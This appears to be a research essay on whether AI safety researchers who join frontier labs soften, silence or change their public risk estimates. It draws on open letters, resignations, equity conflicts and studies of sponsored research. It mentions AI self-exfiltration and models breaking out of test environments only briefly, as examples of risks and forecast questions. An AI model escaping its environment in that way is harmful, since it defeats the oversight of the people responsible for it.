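| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe and strong public support | several, including staff of all three |
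| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | the US government should support international work on tools to slow automated AI development | 1,054: Anthropic 533, OpenAI 330, Google 191 |

These counts can't be read as a trend. The 2023 figure covers only the top of a longer list, and ten of those 12 people were founders or senior executives, so it is good evidence of what the companies' leaders would endorse but very weak evidence about the researchers they hired. The "several" for 2025 comes from a reader's comment on Carlsmith's post.

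The requests also differ in how far they conflict with an employer's plans. A ban on superintelligence would stop the labs from building what they intend to build. The 2026 letter asked only for the means to slow AI development if that became necessary (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive signed it, and OpenAI's said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), so employees of those companies who signed were hardly defying their employers.

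Even so, 267 of the 1,134 people on the saved list, nearly a quarter, signed anonymously. Some may have worried about their managers, others about future employers or strangers online. Nobody can match these people to their earlier statements, so a study of researchers who join labs would have to leave them out.

Anthropic's employees were about three times as likely to sign the open letter as OpenAI's. According to a count in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's staff may be more worried. They may also have found it easier to sign after their chief executive and several co-founders signed, or have heard about the letter from more colleagues.

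A signature can also hide large differences of opinion. The Decoder reported that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberately slowing AI might do more harm than good, but signed because he would rather there be a plan than a panic. Jacob Coxon signed as an Anthropic employee and resigned about six weeks later, accusing AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Soares complained that the letter's phrase "emerging risks" could mean either the recent hacks or the end of humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was ambiguous, but thought this was deliberate and worthwhile because it allowed more people to sign.

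Two signatories allow something close to a before-and-after comparison. Anca Dragan and Dawn Song signed the 2023 statement as professors at Berkeley, then the 2026 letter as senior staff at Google and Meta. The earlier text mentions extinction and the later one does not, but the organisers wrote the texts, so this difference does not show that either signatory toned down her warnings after moving to industry. Dario Amodei signed the same two texts, and he was Anthropic's chief executive both times.

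### What a missing signature means

People may not sign a letter because they disagree with it, never see it, dislike one clause, think the request is too weak, or fear their employer's reaction. Carlsmith, for instance, did not sign the superintelligence statement because of its condition on public support. One person who signed a 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development said two years later that it now seemed a bit premature. That person might refuse to sign a similar letter today while being just as worried about AI.

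A missing signature is weak evidence of disagreement when few of the people who agree with a letter sign it. Suppose 60 of every 100 Anthropic employees agreed with the 2026 letter, and 10 of those 60 signed it. Of the 90 who did not sign, 50 would still agree, or about 56%. Learning that an employee had not signed should therefore lower the estimated chance that she agreed only slightly, from 60% to about 56%.

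Well-known safety researchers who agree with a statement may be much more likely to sign it. If 60 out of 100 agreed and 50 of them signed, only ten of the 50 who didn't sign would agree, or 20%. A missing name would then be fairly good evidence of disagreement or of pressure not to sign, but readers couldn't tell which.

Hubinger, Carlsmith, Leike and Nanda all signed the 2026 letter. Nanda said that having the option of slowing down was "obviously good". A year earlier he had refused to call for a ban, but his view may not have changed, since he could easily support preparing for a slowdown and still think a ban unworkable.

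### Comparing a forum comment with a podcast

The same person can sound much more worried in one place than in another. Suppose coders rate Ruth's statements from 1 (the risk is negligible) to 5 (catastrophe is more likely than not). Her forum comments average 4 and her podcast remarks average 3, both before and after she joins the lab, but how often she makes each changes.

| | Forum comments | Podcast remarks | Average rating |
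|---|---|---|---|
| Before joining | 8, averaging 4 | 2, averaging 3 | 3.8 |
| After joining | 2, averaging 4 | 8, averaging 3 | 3.2 |

Her average falls by 0.6, even though she sounds just as worried as before in each setting. Comparing forum comments only with forum comments, and podcasts only with podcasts, would show no change.

Now suppose that her lab's communications staff also edit her podcasts, and the podcasts' average falls to 2.5. Her overall average after joining would be 2.8, one point lower than before she joined. The move from forums to podcasts accounts for 0.6 of that point, and the fall in her podcast average accounts for the other 0.4. The one-point drop shows how much less alarm the public hears from Ruth, while the half-point drop in her podcasts shows how differently she speaks in the same setting. Both drops could occur without any change in her beliefs.

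Technical language can have a similar effect. Nanda noted that a researcher can say "self-exfiltration" instead of saying that the AI escapes from the data centre, which makes the statement harder for journalists to turn into a headline. A coder who doesn't know the term might also give the technical wording a lower rating, though both wordings describe the same event.

Even forum comments can be hard to rate. In the 2025 discussion, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that racing to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to make it safe seems really bad, and that he wished people could coordinate not to. Some readers took this as a call to stop racing now, but Nanda thought that even someone who opposed any government ban could agree with it. In his comment on the 2026 letter, Gao wrote of a "deadly race" and said that people must coordinate to slow down in order to survive. That sounds more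 urgent, and he worked at OpenAI both times. He may have become more worried during a year of rapid progress, or found it easier to be blunt alongside a thousand other signatories.

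## How do silence and departures distort the picture?

Comparing a researcher's forum comments from different years works only if she kept posting. Labs choose whom to hire, some hires stop posting, and others resign. This affects whose statements an outsider can find, so the average public view can change a lot even if nobody changes their mind.

### Whom the labs hire

Whether people join a lab may depend more on their opinion of the lab than on their p(doom). In *Why I'm joining Anthropic*, written when he left MIRI, Evan Hubinger described his risk estimates as pessimistic and raised the danger of more competition between labs. But he thought high-variance bets, which might turn out very well or very badly, often made sense for someone with his views. One such bet was to build the most advanced models to do the most advanced safety research and gain influence over other labs. He found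 Anthropic's strategy reasonable, though he was "quite uncertain".

Researchers who think a lab's strategy is reckless probably would not apply to work there. A lab's safety staff could therefore be as worried about AI as anyone outside and still be unusually inclined to agree with its plans. Some of those who defend their lab's strategy probably defended it before they joined.

Self-selection can also shift average risk estimates substantially. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that people who came to the Harvard event on AI risk gave a mean estimate of 50.5% before it began. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a mean of 16.2%. The choice to attend probably explains some of this 34-point gap, but not all of it, because the wording and answer format differed slightly and the surveys were more than two years apart.

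The same process can create a gap between researchers at labs and those outside. Suppose 100 safety researchers work outside the labs, half putting the risk at 40% and half at 10%. A lab hires 20 of the hopeful ones and 10 of the worried ones. The 30 joiners then average 20% and the remaining 70 average about 27%, even before the joiners start work. Comparing each person's statements with their own earlier ones removes this gap, provided it would have stayed the same size if the joiners had not been hired.

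Such a comparison still can't show how working at a lab would have affected people who would never join one. Researchers who declined an offer would be a useful comparison group. The lab wanted to hire them too, so they probably resemble the joiners more closely than other outsiders do, at least in reputation and skill, though they presumably differ in what they think of the lab.

### How much a few silent people can hide

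Suppose a lab hires ten researchers with long public records. Five put the risk at 40% and five at 10%, so their mean is 25%. Over the next two years nobody's opinion changes, but four of the five worried researchers stop talking about risk in public. An outsider now finds one estimate of 40% and five of 10%, a mean of 15%. It looks as if the lab has made its researchers much less worried.

If the outsider knows that four people are missing but has no idea what they now think, the most she can do is try every possibility. Call the average of the four missing estimates x. The true mean is then

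(40% + 5 × 10% + 4x) ÷ 10 = 9% + 0.4x

The current mean could be anywhere from 9%, if all four now put the risk at 0%, to 49%, if all four put it at 100%. The six visible estimates alone can't narrow that range. Since the earlier mean was 25%, it could have fallen by as much as 16 points or risen by as much as 24.

The distance between the bounds equals the silent share of the group times 100 points. One silent person among 30 joiners puts the bounds 3.3 points apart, which is more than the 3-point effect in the earlier difference-in-differences example. Outsiders go quiet too, and if a tenth of the comparison group does, the bounds on the difference between the groups widen by another 10 points.

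In practice, silence is usually much more common than this. Mowshowitz reproduced a count showing that 1,095 of about 26,000 employees at the three labs, or 4%, had signed the July 2026 letter. If those people had each published a p(doom) and their colleagues had not, the average for all staff could fall anywhere in a range 96 percentage points wide. Silence is probably less common among well-known safety researchers, since Mowshowitz thought far more than 4% of the biggest names had signed.

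Asking the missing people is the best way to narrow the bounds. Each reply in the example narrows the range by 10 points, even if the person answers anonymously. If nobody replies, the investigator has to make an assumption, such as that none of the four silent researchers has moved more than 15 points from their last public figure. Each of them would then be between 25% and 55%, and the true mean would be between 19% and 31%. This range is far more useful, but the 15-point limit is a guess, and a sceptic could reasonably argue for 30.

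She might instead assume that the silent researchers are, on average, at least as worried as those still talking. The lower bound would then rise from 9% to 15%, and the upper bound would stay at 49%. The assumption is plausible if people stay quiet to avoid alarming headlines, but less so if they have stopped worrying and find the subject boring.

Filling each gap with the person's last known estimate assumes that people who went silent have not changed their minds, which is what the study is trying to find out. The method gives the correct figure here, exactly 25%, only because that assumption happens to be true.

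Dropping the silent researchers from both periods is a little better. The six who kept talking averaged 15% both before and after, so the false fall disappears. But if the four silent researchers had gone from 40% to 20%, the mean for all ten would have fallen by 8 percentage points, and this comparison would still show no change.

Using the median instead of the mean also reduces the uncertainty. The median of ten estimates is halfway between the fifth and sixth when they are in order. In this example, it is between 10% and 25% whatever the four missing people think, a range of 15 points instead of 40 for the mean. The range is narrower because a few unknown answers, however extreme, can move the median only as far as the neighbouring estimates.

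### Has one person gone quiet, or has everyone?

We can't attribute a researcher's silence after joining a lab to her job without knowing how much she would have written otherwise. Nobody seems to have published a count of joiners' posts before and after hiring. The nearest thing is an informal list in *sunwillrise's Shortform* (sunwillrise, 2024) of about ten prominent authors who had become less active on LessWrong.

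The list is poor evidence that labs silence people. It included Alex Turner, then at Google DeepMind, but he had grown tired of arguing on the forum before DeepMind hired him. It also included Richard Ngo, who had already left OpenAI when the list appeared. Three others on it, MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, the blogger Scott Alexander and the independent essayist gwern, had never joined a frontier lab.

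Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, replied that any explanation has to improve on the simple one that most people don't keep blogging for ten years. Gwern said he now preferred to write for his own website and got less out of arguing than he used to. He said he would be suspicious of a writer who posted as much on LessWrong in 2025 as in 2015, because it would suggest they had not grown.

Labs may also hire people at their most productive, which would make some decline likely anyway. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* found that researchers who moved from universities to industry had the highest publication totals and citation averages of any group. Researchers already in industry published the fewest papers a year but received about twice as many citations per paper as academics. They may have published only what seemed worth the effort, and a safety researcher who joins a lab and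 writes one careful post instead of six quick ones could be doing the same.

A few prolific writers can distort a forum's total output, so comparing a joiner's output with that total is an imperfect correction. *Metric haven quick stats on how Inkhaven impacted LessWrong* describes the effect of a 2025 writing programme whose participants posted almost every day. The number of posts on the site rose from 477 to 749, and 24 people accounted for the increase. A researcher who wrote five posts in each period would have seen her share of the total fall by more than a third, from 1.05% to 0.67%.

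Trends also differ between kinds of writing. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where many safety researchers post, people wrote fewer posts and comments as 2023 went on. Comments fell especially fast because the year had begun with furious arguments about scandals, including the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. But from March, AI safety was the most common topic. A researcher who joined a lab that January and commented less by the summer may only have been following the forum's general decline, but if she wrote fewer posts about AI, she was going against the trend.

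A better baseline would be the typical change among outsiders who used to write about as much as the joiner, on the same subjects and in the same format. Suppose Ruth, the joiner, wrote 20 posts in the year before she joined her lab and 8 in the year after, while similar outsiders typically went from 20 to 14. Ruth would have written about 43% fewer posts than the 14 their trend predicts.

Some of that drop could just be due to a heavier workload. Her posts on other subjects offer a rough check. Suppose 10 of her original 20 posts were about AI risk and the other 10 were book reviews and travel notes. If she now writes four posts about risk and four on other subjects, the most likely explanation is that she is busy. If she writes one post about risk and seven book reviews, she has some time to write, and either her interests have changed or something is discouraging her from writing about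 risk. It would also help to compare her with outsiders who took on demanding work in the same year, such as founding a nonprofit.

Researchers who join a lab can also start writing for colleagues instead of the public. Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* began as a document for Anthropic staff, and he published an adapted version about a month later. If he hadn't, he would have written just as much about the dangers of AI, but a count of his public posts would have missed the document.

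Hubinger has also kept using *evhub's Shortform* (evhub, 2022), a page for short posts that he opened under his username before he joined Anthropic. In one entry he asked readers what Anthropic should do differently, and warned them that he probably wouldn't reply because he wanted to avoid revealing anything private. Counting only his replies there would make him look unresponsive, even though he was actively posting and inviting criticism of his employer.

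### Did optimists publish more readily?

The public record may already have been lopsided before these researchers joined labs. Michael Aird compared the averages from Rob Bensinger's 2021 survey of people working on long-term AI risk with the estimates in his own database, and they ranked roughly fourth highest out of about 15. Aird had expected them to fall near the middle, because many of the earlier estimates came from people at the same organisations.

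Bensinger guessed that optimists had been more likely to publish their risk estimates. He argued that someone who calls a risk small but worth attention sounds like a sober scientist, while someone who calls it large sounds like a doomsday prophet. Pessimists might also worry about starting a panic, or about being accused of starting one. And because so few people published estimates, the first few could have set the tone. If those came from optimists, other optimists would feel encouraged to publish and pessimists would hold back.

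Another participant had similarly noticed that they unintentionally gave unusually low chances of transformative AI arriving within ten years when talking to people who might find high probabilities off-putting. Even in a survey that was probably anonymous, they felt uneasy about answering 65% when they expected respected colleagues to say 10%.

Aird objected that if this theory were right, and pessimists spoke freely only when nobody could identify them, other anonymous surveys should also have produced high figures. Three earlier ones, of attendees at a 2008 conference, machine learning researchers, and a group of specialists much like Bensinger's own, had all produced notably lower figures than his. Aird thought it more likely that something about Bensinger's survey had attracted pessimists or encouraged high answers.

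The participant who had felt uneasy about answering 65% replied that 2008 was a long time ago and that machine learning researchers reason differently about the subject. That leaves the third survey, apparently the one by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, as a fair counterexample, though the many differences between the two questionnaires weaken it.

Aird's objection shows that anonymity alone doesn't guarantee a high figure, but it leaves open whether public estimates were frank, because nobody had asked the same people the same question both publicly and anonymously. If Bensinger was right, the worried researchers who later joined labs may have understated their fears for years, or never given a number. Any "before" figures they gave would then be too low, and a study that relied on them could miss a real softening.

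By late 2026, when a single warning could reach more people than most newspapers do, sounding alarmed about AI probably carried less social risk than it had in 2021.

### Coxon resigns and Hubinger agrees

Jacob Coxon announced in September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic, after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake for civilisation, while Anthropic's staff understood it well but had trapped themselves in a race to get there first. Huamani (2026) reported in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

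His criticism was narrower than some of the coverage implied. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that he thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but did not call it fake. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors, but feared that it would. He still held equity in OpenAI, but none in Anthropic.

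The next day Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct, and gave his estimate of more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it lacked a plan for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. He didn't resign. Coxon could no longer accept the reasoning that careful people should build dangerous systems because less careful people otherwise will. Hubinger had found a similar argument reasonable when he joined.

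Some worried researchers stay at the labs and speak publicly. Marks, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's thread well worth reading and said he worked there because he hoped to make extinction less likely.

Marks added that more senior employees at AI companies are generally more concerned. If labs steadily lost everyone who was frightened, the most senior staff would more likely be the calmest. But Marks gave no figures, and there are other explanations. Senior staff may have been more worried when they arrived, may know more about unreleased models, or may feel safer admitting their fears to colleagues.

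Coxon does not belong in a study of safety researchers who joined labs. He worked on pretraining, the stage where a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, so his job was to make models more capable. There is also no known public estimate from him before OpenAI hired him, and he may have been just as worried then. His case is more relevant to speech inside the labs. It suggests that people who build models at Anthropic discuss extinction seriously, and that at least two of its safety researchers could agree with him in public without losing their jobs in the days that followed.

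It also partly counters one side's argument in the forum exchange about worried insiders, that such people had chosen safety work because they were already afraid. Coxon chose pretraining instead of safety work, but he is only one person, and he could have been afraid before he made that choice.

### What leavers do to the average

Daniel Kokotajlo is a better example of a researcher who joined a lab and then left. He had published forecasts about AI before OpenAI hired him. He resigned in 2024, writing that he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time it built artificial general intelligence. He also refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Since then he has spoken more, publishing regular forecasts with the AI Futures Project.

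Kokotajlo's later statements haven't all been gloomier than his earlier ones. When the July 2026 letter appeared, he revised his probabilities for how the world will handle AI, and Mowshowitz described him as substantially more optimistic that people would choose wisely. Kokotajlo called the numbers guesses and said they also reflected other evidence from the previous two months. A study that ended when he left OpenAI would have missed this revision.

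The hypothetical ten joiners, five at 40% and five at 10%, can also show how much departures matter. Again nobody changes their mind, but this time all ten keep talking and five resign. Three of the five are worried and say so in posts that make the news. The other two are hopeful and leave quietly, one to start a company and one to look after a new baby.

| Whose estimates the investigator averages | Mean |
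|---|---|
| All ten joiners | 25% |
| The five who still work at the lab | 22% |
| The five who left | 28% |
| The three whose resignations made the news | 40% |

Averaging only current employees makes the people a lab hired look more contented than they are, by 3 points. The error grows to 15 points in the other direction if we count only the famous resignations, mostly because this leaves out the two people who left quietly. A researcher who leaves for family reasons and thinks things will probably be fine rarely makes headlines.

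News coverage also varies from one warning to the next. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) notes that others had already said what Coxon said in one form or another. Anthropic had about 5,600 employees that July, by Mowshowitz's count, so Coxon's post represents the view of one employee in 5,600, however many people read it. Nolan wrote that earlier public criticism of this kind had mostly targeted OpenAI. Someone who collected resignations from memory would find a burst of alarm at Anthropic in September 2026, which may reflect the public mood after that summer's hacking incidents as much as any change among its researchers.

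Even a resignation that reporters treat as a warning can have several motives. Axios' *AI+* (2026) opened its February report on insiders raising the alarm with an Anthropic researcher who was leaving partly to write poetry. Paul Christiano left OpenAI mainly to do more theoretical work, and Turner left DeepMind over a military contract. A researcher who coded every departure as a protest about extinction would be at least partly wrong about all three.

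Medical trials have long faced the same problem, because the patients who stop taking a drug are often those who feel worse. Trials usually handle this by keeping every patient in the group they started in, whether or not they finish the treatment. A study of joiners could likewise follow, for the full two years, everyone a lab hired, including those who left. It should record whether people made each statement before or after leaving, since leaving can change what they are free to say.

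The study would also need to record job changes by month. Coxon spent only four months at Anthropic, so a yearly check of staff lists could easily have missed his time there. Some people will also say nothing publicly after leaving. For them, the investigator will again have to use worst-case bounds unless she can persuade them to answer a short private questionnaire.

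## Is movement towards an employer's view bias or learning?

Some real change in a researcher's views may remain after an investigator has allowed for silence, changed audiences and shifts across the field. Suppose Ruth put the chance of catastrophe at 30% before she joined her lab and now puts it at 20%, even in a private questionnaire. Similar researchers outside the labs still say 30%, while most of her new colleagues say 10%. Her job is the most likely reason she changed her mind, but it may have misled her or taught her something.

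### How a job could bend someone's judgement

A job can bias Ruth without anyone telling her what to think. Much of the evidence about AI risk is ambiguous, so she often has to decide whether a strange test result was a fluke or needs another week of work. The worrying answer might delay a release that her friends have spent months on and lower the value of her shares. If she leans slightly towards the reassuring answer each time, no single decision will feel like a compromise.

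Small errors of this kind add up. Suppose Ruth starts at 30%, or odds of about 0.43, and sees ten results that should not change her estimate at all, but she finds each one mildly reassuring and lowers her odds by 5%. Her odds are then

0.43 × 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.26

or a probability of about 20%. Ten small mistakes would explain her whole change of view, and she would probably describe it as learning from experience.

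### The argument over Carlsmith's equity

A commenter on Joe Carlsmith's November 2025 post about joining Anthropic asked why he was comfortable taking equity. The commenter thought anyone helping to design Claude's character should make sure they would not lose a fortune if they concluded further training was unsafe.

Carlsmith agreed that he had a conflict of interest. Equity might distort what he believed about a model's safety, or he might see the danger clearly and still be tempted to do what paid better, which would not show up in his risk estimates. He accepted that refusing the shares would help a good deal, though even a cash salary gives people a reason not to annoy their employer. But the money was too much to turn down casually, so he decided to accept the equity for now, reconsider once he knew the job, and give it up if that seemed right.

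He was also unsure what rule would be best for everyone. If labs paid safety staff only in cash and did not make up the difference, safety work would pay much less than work on making models more capable, and some good researchers would choose the better-paid work.

The Anthropic employee who said that equity hardly biased them gave several reasons. They did not notice themselves thinking about their shares when arguing inside the company for something commercially costly. They also argued that someone influenced by their wealth would have put more effort into saving tax. The employee had legally pledged half of their equity to charity, which still leaves them an interest in Anthropic's success because the charities gain when the shares rise. But they reckoned that colleagues' much larger donations to similar causes already supplied 99% of that incentive. This is a decent argument that giving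 up one person's shares would change little, but it doesn't show that the employee is unbiased, because the incentive remains whoever owns the shares.

Another reader replied that failing to notice an influence is weak evidence that it is absent. Research on psychologists who assess defendants for courts supports this. *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment* reports that these evaluators see more bias in their peers than in themselves, though they can't all be less biased than their peers, and that they recommend willpower and introspection as remedies. The Anthropic employee accepted that readers had little reason to take the claim on trust, but remained confident in it.

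The employee worried more about social surroundings than equity, and thought that living in Berkeley or San Francisco had easily ten times as much effect on how someone sees these questions. Another participant found it plausible that having all your friends and colleagues believe something is more compromising than owning shares, but concluded that lab researchers should both refuse the equity and plan explicitly how to resist their colleagues' opinions.

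The same participant said that AI pessimists need such a plan too. Ruth, for example, may have said 30% at her university partly because everybody around her did, so her move to 20% could come from a new bias or from an old one wearing off.

### What insiders can learn

Carlsmith planned to stay in touch with people who see AI differently, but he refused to promise that his views would not move closer to those of Anthropic's staff. He saw no strong enough reason to mistrust in advance the conclusions he would reach there. His refusal seems right, because a researcher who kept such a promise would have to ignore good evidence whenever it supported her colleagues' views.

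Lab staff can see unreleased models, failed experiments that nobody wrote up, and what managers do when a safety test threatens a deadline. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* tries to estimate this advantage in months. According to the essay, a two-month lead could represent far more information when AI is improving very fast.

Insiders do not all have the same access to information. *How useful is the information you get* notes that employees can't see all the confidential information relevant to risk, and its writer hears a lot from lab staff who want outsiders to be well informed. A critic who advises engineers never to work at frontier labs expects the labs to reserve their most sensitive information for senior researchers. If Ruth is a junior employee, a well-connected friend at a nonprofit might know nearly as much as she does, and she may have adopted her colleagues'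 conclusions without seeing the evidence for them.

Real information can also mislead Ruth if she sees only part of it. Suppose a model would pass a safety test 80% of the time if things are going well and 40% of the time if catastrophe is coming. A pass is twice as likely in the good case, so it should halve her odds of catastrophe, taking her from 30% to about 18%. But suppose the team ran three independent versions of the test and told her only about one that the model passed. The chance of at least one pass in three is 99% in the good case and 78% in the bad one, so a pass should lower her estimate only to about 25%. If she didn't know about the other two tests, she would move seven points too far, even though the report was true and her reasoning was correct.

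In another online discussion, someone predicted that if they joined Anthropic, any Anthropic-like views they held a year later would come mostly from who chooses to work there and from talking to colleagues, which they considered broadly good. A critic replied that colleagues can pass on their own biases. On this view, Ruth could be indifferent to money and still pick up opinions from people who are not. The critic also worried that lab employees increasingly leave some of their thinking to their company's AI models and may repeat the models' answers as their own views.

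### Drug trials and expert witnesses

Medical researchers have spent decades measuring how funding relates to scientific conclusions. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence, combined 75 papers comparing company-sponsored drug and device studies with other studies. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 17% to 37%) and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (19% to 51%). If 50 of every 100 other studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would.

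The sponsored studies looked no worse on the usual checks for bias, and they were better at concealing who received which treatment. But their conclusions matched their own results less often, which suggests some researchers described the same kind of result more favourably when the manufacturer funded the study.

The figures can't show how much of the gap is bias, because companies also choose which studies to fund, and they may know from early work which drugs are promising. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials that industry funded alone, compared with 80% of those it funded with others. Companies might influence the trials they control, or they might be more willing to fund a trial alone when they expect the drug to succeed.

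Ruth's estimate is a judgement, so studies of experts' recommendations are closer to her case. Cochrane's *Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines* compared documents whose authors had financial ties to industry with documents whose authors had none. A ratio above 1 means authors with financial ties recommended a drug or device more often.

| Type of document | Ratio of favourable recommendations | 95% confidence interval |
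|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 1.26 | 0.93 to 1.69 |
| Advisory committee reports | 1.20 | 0.99 to 1.45 |
| Opinion pieces | 2.62 | 0.91 to 7.55 |
| Narrative reviews | 1.20 | 0.97 to 1.49 |
| All four together | 1.26 | 1.09 to 1.44 |

The ratio for each type of document is compatible with 1, meaning no difference, but the combined ratio is not. Fifteen of the 21 studies in the review compared documents that may have differed in other ways, such as covering different drugs. Only one study looked at a non-financial conflict of interest. It found that guidelines with radiologists among their authors recommended routine breast screening about twice as often as the others, but it covered only 12 guidelines and the result could easily be chance. The medical evidence therefore doesn't settle whether Carlsmith should worry more about bias from his shares or from his colleagues.

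An experiment with expert witnesses is better evidence that an employer can change someone's judgement. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess sexual offenders' risk. They led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Each expert met a lawyer and scored the same four case files, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*.

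Prosecution experts tended to give higher risk scores than defence experts. The largest difference for any offender was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average prosecution expert scored that offender higher than about 80% of the defence experts did. None of the experts had chosen a side, and they all had the same information, so neither selection nor learning can explain the gap. Not every expert was biased, but Murrie concluded that experts were "less objective than they thought".

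Outside the laboratory, selection probably adds to this effect. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists about death-penalty cases. About 9% would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and they opposed the death penalty more strongly than those who would work for either side.

Later experiments had mixed results. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) asked 159 psychologists and psychology students to judge how credible an accusation of child abuse was. On a scale from 0 to 100, those hired by the alleged victim's lawyer rated it about 27 on average and those hired by the defence about 20, a difference that could be due to chance. But the two groups differed in which evidence they called most important, and a structured method for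 comparing explanations did not noticeably help. Ruth's lab might similarly affect which facts she mentions before it affects her number.

These findings make it quite plausible that a lab job could bias Ruth, but they don't show by how much, because her situation differs from the ones studied. A drug company clearly benefits if a trial finds that its product works, whereas a lab's leaders may themselves say that AI could kill everyone. The expert witnesses worked for one side in a dispute, while Ruth's managers may have hired her to find problems. But she has spent years with her employer and owns part of it, and those ties are much stronger than a single paid assignment.

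Even in medicine, commercial interests do not always distort results in the expected direction. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* compared animal experiments on cholesterol-lowering drugs. Studies without company funding found larger benefits, although company-sponsored ones more often drew favourable conclusions. One possible reason is that a company about to pay for human trials wants to know early if a drug will fail. An AI lab may likewise want honest answers about a model's dangers before releasing it.

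### Can she name evidence that others can check?

If Ruth learned something, she should be able to say what it was, and outsiders could then judge whether it justifies a fall of ten points. Her explanation is more convincing if she said beforehand what would change her mind, because people can usually find a respectable reason for a view they have already adopted. In 2019, for example, Paul Christiano described the kind of AI behaviour that would make him more pessimistic.

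She might fail this test only because her evidence is confidential. In that case, her lab could show the same material to outside reviewers under a confidentiality agreement and ask for their estimates before and after they read it. If the reviewers went from 30% to 26%, the material would justify roughly four of Ruth's ten points. Bias might explain the other six, or she might have learned something from experience that documents can't convey. The lab would have to share the worrying results as well as the reassuring ones, and someone other than the lab should pay the reviewers, given what happened to the forensic experts.

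The evidence Ruth names may be true but picked because it suits her, so she should also list the strongest findings on the other side and explain why they persuaded her less.

### Do insiders' forecasts prove more accurate?

Nobody can wait for a catastrophe to find out whether 20% was a better estimate of its probability than 30%, and one event would hardly settle it anyway. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review, similarly notes that experts have no track record of predicting AI that matches people across the board. But insiders and outsiders can forecast smaller events. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* discusses a survey of such forecasts. About half the survey's questions were on benchmarks related to AI research, and half were on effects such as cyberattacks, revenue and public opinion.

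The Brier score is a common way to mark such forecasts. It is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose each event really has a 20% chance, and Ruth says 20% while an outsider says 30%. Over many questions, Ruth would average 0.16 and the outsider 0.17, and it would take about 500 independent questions to have an 80% chance of showing that Ruth was better. If the outsider said 60%, about 30 questions would be enough, so the test works best on questions where the two groups disagree sharply.

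Insiders probably know more about some things. Bradley, Gokkaya and Liu (2017), in *Thinking of becoming an equity analyst?*, found that stock analysts who had previously worked in the industry they covered forecast earnings 3.6% more accurately. That advantage is modest, and the analysts had left the industry. The finding is also about earnings, and a lab researcher could forecast benchmark scores very well but be badly wrong about whether a future model will obey people.

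A person can also be accurate in general and biased about one employer. *The Job Rating Game* (Kempf, 2019) found that more accurate credit-rating analysts were more likely to get jobs at investment banks, and that the prospect of such a job seemed to make analysts work harder. But analysts who rated a particular bank's deals generously were more likely to be hired by that bank. *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (2016) found that analysts who were about to join a company they rated had inflated its ratings, but found no sign that they had inflated other companies' ratings.

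Lab staff should therefore forecast events at their own company and at its rivals separately, such as the chance that one of each company's models will break out of a test environment in the next six months. If inside knowledge explains their views, their forecasts should be most accurate for their own lab. If they forecast well for rivals but repeatedly underestimate the chances for their own employer, bias is the better explanation.

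### Do views revert after people leave?

When Ruth leaves the lab, she will keep most of what she learned, but she will no longer eat lunch with her colleagues there or depend on the company for her salary. Suppose she goes back to a university and her private estimate rises from 20% to 28%, with no new evidence and no change among outsiders. That would suggest eight points of her ten-point drop depended on being at the lab. If her estimate stayed at 20%, learning would be a more likely explanation.

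Neither result is decisive. She may keep her shares and her friends after leaving, so a bias could easily last. Her new colleagues could also pull her back towards 30%, which would make genuine learning look like a bias that had worn off. What she knew may also go out of date. Christiano's departure from OpenAI can't test this, because there is no clear figure from before he joined and so no known shift to reverse.

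People who leave because they became frightened make the test even harder to interpret, since their views changed before they left. People who leave for unrelated reasons, such as a partner's job in another city, would be much better subjects. The investigator should ask for their views in private, because leaving can make people more willing to say what they already believed.

A similar comparison could help to separate the influence of money from that of colleagues. If Carlsmith gave up his equity and kept his job, he would have the same colleagues but a smaller financial interest. A change in his estimates soon afterwards would suggest that the equity had influenced them, though he might have given it up because his views were already changing.

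### Do staff at rival labs move towards different positions?

Suppose two researchers both put the risk at 30%. One joins a lab where people typically say 10%, and the other joins a lab where people typically say 50%. A year later, the first says 22% and the second says 39%. Public evidence alone probably wouldn't move two similar people so far in opposite directions. If the same thing happened to dozens of pairs, the labs would almost certainly be responsible.

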